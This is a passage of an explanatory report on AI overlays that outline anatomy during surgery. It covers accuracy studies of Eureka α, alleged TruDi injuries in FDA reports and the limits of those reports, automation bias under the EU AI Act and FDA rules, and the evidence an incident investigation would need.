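
0.46 = (2 × P × 0.53) / (P + 0.53)

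P ≈ 0.41

About 59% of the coloured area would then be outside the tissue experts had marked, and the system would miss 47% of that tissue. These errors may be less serious than they sound, because loose connective tissue has fine fibres with vague edges, and colour in roughly the right layer could still help. But a surgeon shouldn't treat every blue patch as safe to cut.

According to NS Medical Devices, Eureka α appears on a secondary monitor, separate from the main surgical display. The hernia team, however, used the Eureka monitor as its primary display and referred to the coloured picture while operating. Developers can't assume that hospitals will keep an overlay on a secondary monitor just because it was intended for one.

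The most direct evidence on nerves from live surgery is older and comes from an earlier prototype, which Ryu, Goto and colleagues tested in ten bowel operations (*Real-time Artificial Intelligence Navigation-Assisted Anatomical Recognition in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, 2023). At set points, they checked whether trainees could recognise a nerve that the attending surgeon had recognised. Trainees who did not recognise it looked at the AI's picture.

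| Nerves | Trainee failed to recognise them | AI then helped |
|---|---|---|
| Right hypogastric | 9 of 24 checks | 9 of 9 |
| Lumbar splanchnic | 8 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Both hypogastric | 10 of 24 | 10 of 10 |
| Pelvic visceral | 12 of 16 | 3 of 12 |

In the first three rows, the AI helped junior trainees in 23 of 24 checks and senior trainees in 4 of 48. Trainees missed the nerves in the last row most often, and the AI usually couldn't help. The paper doesn't report how often the AI coloured something that wasn't a nerve, or whether trainees accepted those errors. The attending surgeon had already found the nerve, so a wrong colour would have been fairly easy to correct.

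Other Japanese studies are about teaching. In *Artificial intelligence-supported system of surgical anatomy recognition may facilitate the understanding* (Okumura, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2025), medical students watched a stomach operation with or without Eureka's colours, then drew on still images where they would cut. *An artificial intelligence-based nerve recognition model is useful as surgical support technology* (Kinoshita, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024) studied nerves in rectal surgery, and some of the team worked for Anaut. Mita and colleagues cite it as finding that learning with Eureka improved nerve recognition. Such results support using Eureka in a classroom, but they don't show what a surgeon does when it colours the wrong tissue during an operation.

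### Injuries reported with TruDi

The most serious allegations about AI in live surgery concern the TruDi Navigation System, which ear, nose and throat surgeons use in sinus operations. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found at least ten injuries in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one case, fluid from around the brain leaked through the nose. In another, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

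Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that TruDi was arguably safer before software changes added AI. A lawyer in the other case told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not see those records, which are under a court order, and could not verify the allegations.

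Acclarent, which sold TruDi, denies the claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the navigation system or its AI and any alleged injury. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two lawsuits don't show that different surgeons had the same problem. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent.

According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. If the display shows that path during the operation, the path is an AI overlay in the broad sense, because the surgeon can follow it while working. But the alleged errors mostly concerned the position of an instrument, which surgical navigation normally determines through instrument tracking and registration. Both can go wrong without any AI.

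The reports could therefore describe several faults. The tracking or registration may have been wrong, which was also possible before 2021. The AI may have mislabelled the anatomy, so that a correctly tracked instrument appeared to be in a safer place than it was. The software update that added the AI may also have disturbed another part of the system. Only mislabelled anatomy would clearly be a wrong AI overlay. Reuters' account doesn't establish which of these faults occurred, if any, or whether the surgeons were using the AI functions at the time.

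One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. That figure is hard to interpret unless we know what it measured. A Dice score of 80% would match the agreement between trainees and consultants who outlined the sella, but a system that gave the wrong instrument position in one operation in five would be unusable.

### Why the FDA reports can't show a cause or a rate

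Before Acclarent added AI, TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In roughly four years afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events:

Before AI: 8 / 3 ≈ 2.7 reports a year

After AI: 100 / 4 = 25 reports a year

That is about a ninefold increase, but the FDA's reports don't include the number of operations, so they can't be turned into a rate. If surgeons used TruDi in nine times as many operations, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Ten injuries would be one in 1,000 if there had been 10,000 operations, and one in 20,000 if there had been 200,000.

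The number of injuries is uncertain too. US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain deaths and serious injuries, but individual clinicians can choose whether to report, so some events never reach the FDA. The agency also sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Publicity or a lawsuit can lead people to report problems they would not otherwise have reported, which makes a product look more dangerous even if it works the same as before.

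The reports can't establish that the AI caused an injury or rule it out, because they often lack detail and manufacturers' trade secrets are removed before publication. Surgeons can also damage an artery without any navigation system. Integra is right that a report may show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

The same problem affects AI devices in general. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have nothing to do with AI, but a surgeon who reports a wrong position on the screen may be unable to tell that software caused it.

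One report, much more specific about the AI, claimed that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse fetal ultrasound images, was labelling structures as the wrong body parts. If the claim is true, an operator could follow the wrong label. But the report doesn't say that any patient was harmed, and the owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence that a product has a fault. Researchers found 182 recalls linked to 60 AI devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But even a recall for faulty software doesn't show that an operator believed the software's output.

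### What the rules ask about operator trust

European and American rules both consider the person using the AI, but neither sets a limit on how often operators may follow a wrong overlay.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is usual for software that guides surgery. Those overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

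The London system's pedal would make it easy to meet the requirement that users be able to stop the AI. Detecting malfunctions is harder, since a steady, plausible outline around the wrong tissue looks the same as a correct one. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because people can follow bad advice without realising it, as in the coffee-machine experiment. A developer could warn about over-reliance in the manual and teach every surgeon the warning without changing how often surgeons follow a wrong outline. Article 14 does not explicitly require a test of this.

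The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports an amendment that delayed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The requirements could still change before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

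In the United States, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation, provided the clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. An AI that outlines anatomy on surgical video is therefore a medical device, even if the surgeon can easily compare the outline with the tissue.

The FDA's rule for software that marks lesions during endoscopy comes closest to a set of requirements for live overlays. Developers must test the algorithm both alone and in clinical use, and measure how much the software degrades the image and how long it delays the video and the marks. They must also show that intended users can operate the product safely and correctly. These requirements address several of the problems with overlays, but a developer could meet them with good average results and never report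 how often endoscopists acted on false marks.

Many other AI devices face less demanding requirements. Manufacturers can satisfy the FDA by citing an older device that had no AI, according to Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation quoted in Tuoi Tre News. Most don't have to test the new device on patients. The FDA also has fewer specialists to review their submissions. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main units were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025, although the health department says it applies the same rigorous standards as before.

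DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for researchers, comes closest to requiring the right evidence. It covers early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions, and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report the system's errors, how users prepared, and how far users agreed with the AI, including why they rejected its recommendations or changed their own minds. Khan and colleagues followed the guideline and were open about the AI's errors, but wrote much less about changed decisions. Because DECIDE-AI is only a reporting guideline, it sets no minimum accuracy, and a study can follow every item and still find that the system is dangerous.

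### What an incident report would need

To show that an overlay misled an operator, an investigator has to establish that the overlay was wrong, that the operator saw it and acted on it, and that the operator would have acted differently without it. The investigator can't establish any of these from a description of the injury and the name of the product alone.

| Information | What it would help to establish |
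|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Which model produced the overlay, since an update may have changed it |
| The original video and the overlay as displayed, with matching times | What was on the screen at the moment of the cut, including any delay |
| A log of when the overlay was on, and which monitor the operator was watching | Whether the operator could have seen it |
| The operator's judgement before seeing the overlay | Whether the overlay changed the plan |
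| The position and movement of the instrument | Whether the operator followed the overlay |
| A later scan, or another surgeon's review of the original video | Where the structure really was |
| Results from a Doppler probe or image guidance | Whether the operator had evidence against the overlay |

Suppose a surgeon points to the edge of the sella, presses the pedal, then opens the bone 3 mm further, as far as the AI's outline, and cuts an artery there. A recording of this would be strong evidence that the overlay misled the surgeon. If the surgeon had pointed to the same wrong place before pressing the pedal, the AI's outline would only have matched an existing mistake. This distinction matters in practice because in most of the cases where readers in the lung pathology trial repeated the AI's error, the diagnosis made without AI had also been wrong.

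Hospitals could collect much of this information with existing equipment. The London team recorded the endoscope video, the overlays and the operating theatre. If the surgeon said a few words before each pedal press, the recording would also include the surgeon's first judgement. The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not specifically require them to log every outline. A log showing only that the software was running would be of little use after an injury.

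A manufacturer would also have to count the operations that used the overlay before anyone could calculate an injury rate. Hospitals would need to record the wrong outlines that surgeons noticed and rejected. If they investigate only injuries, they will find cases in which surgeons followed a wrong overlay but miss those in which surgeons caught the error, so surgeons will appear to trust overlays more blindly than they do.
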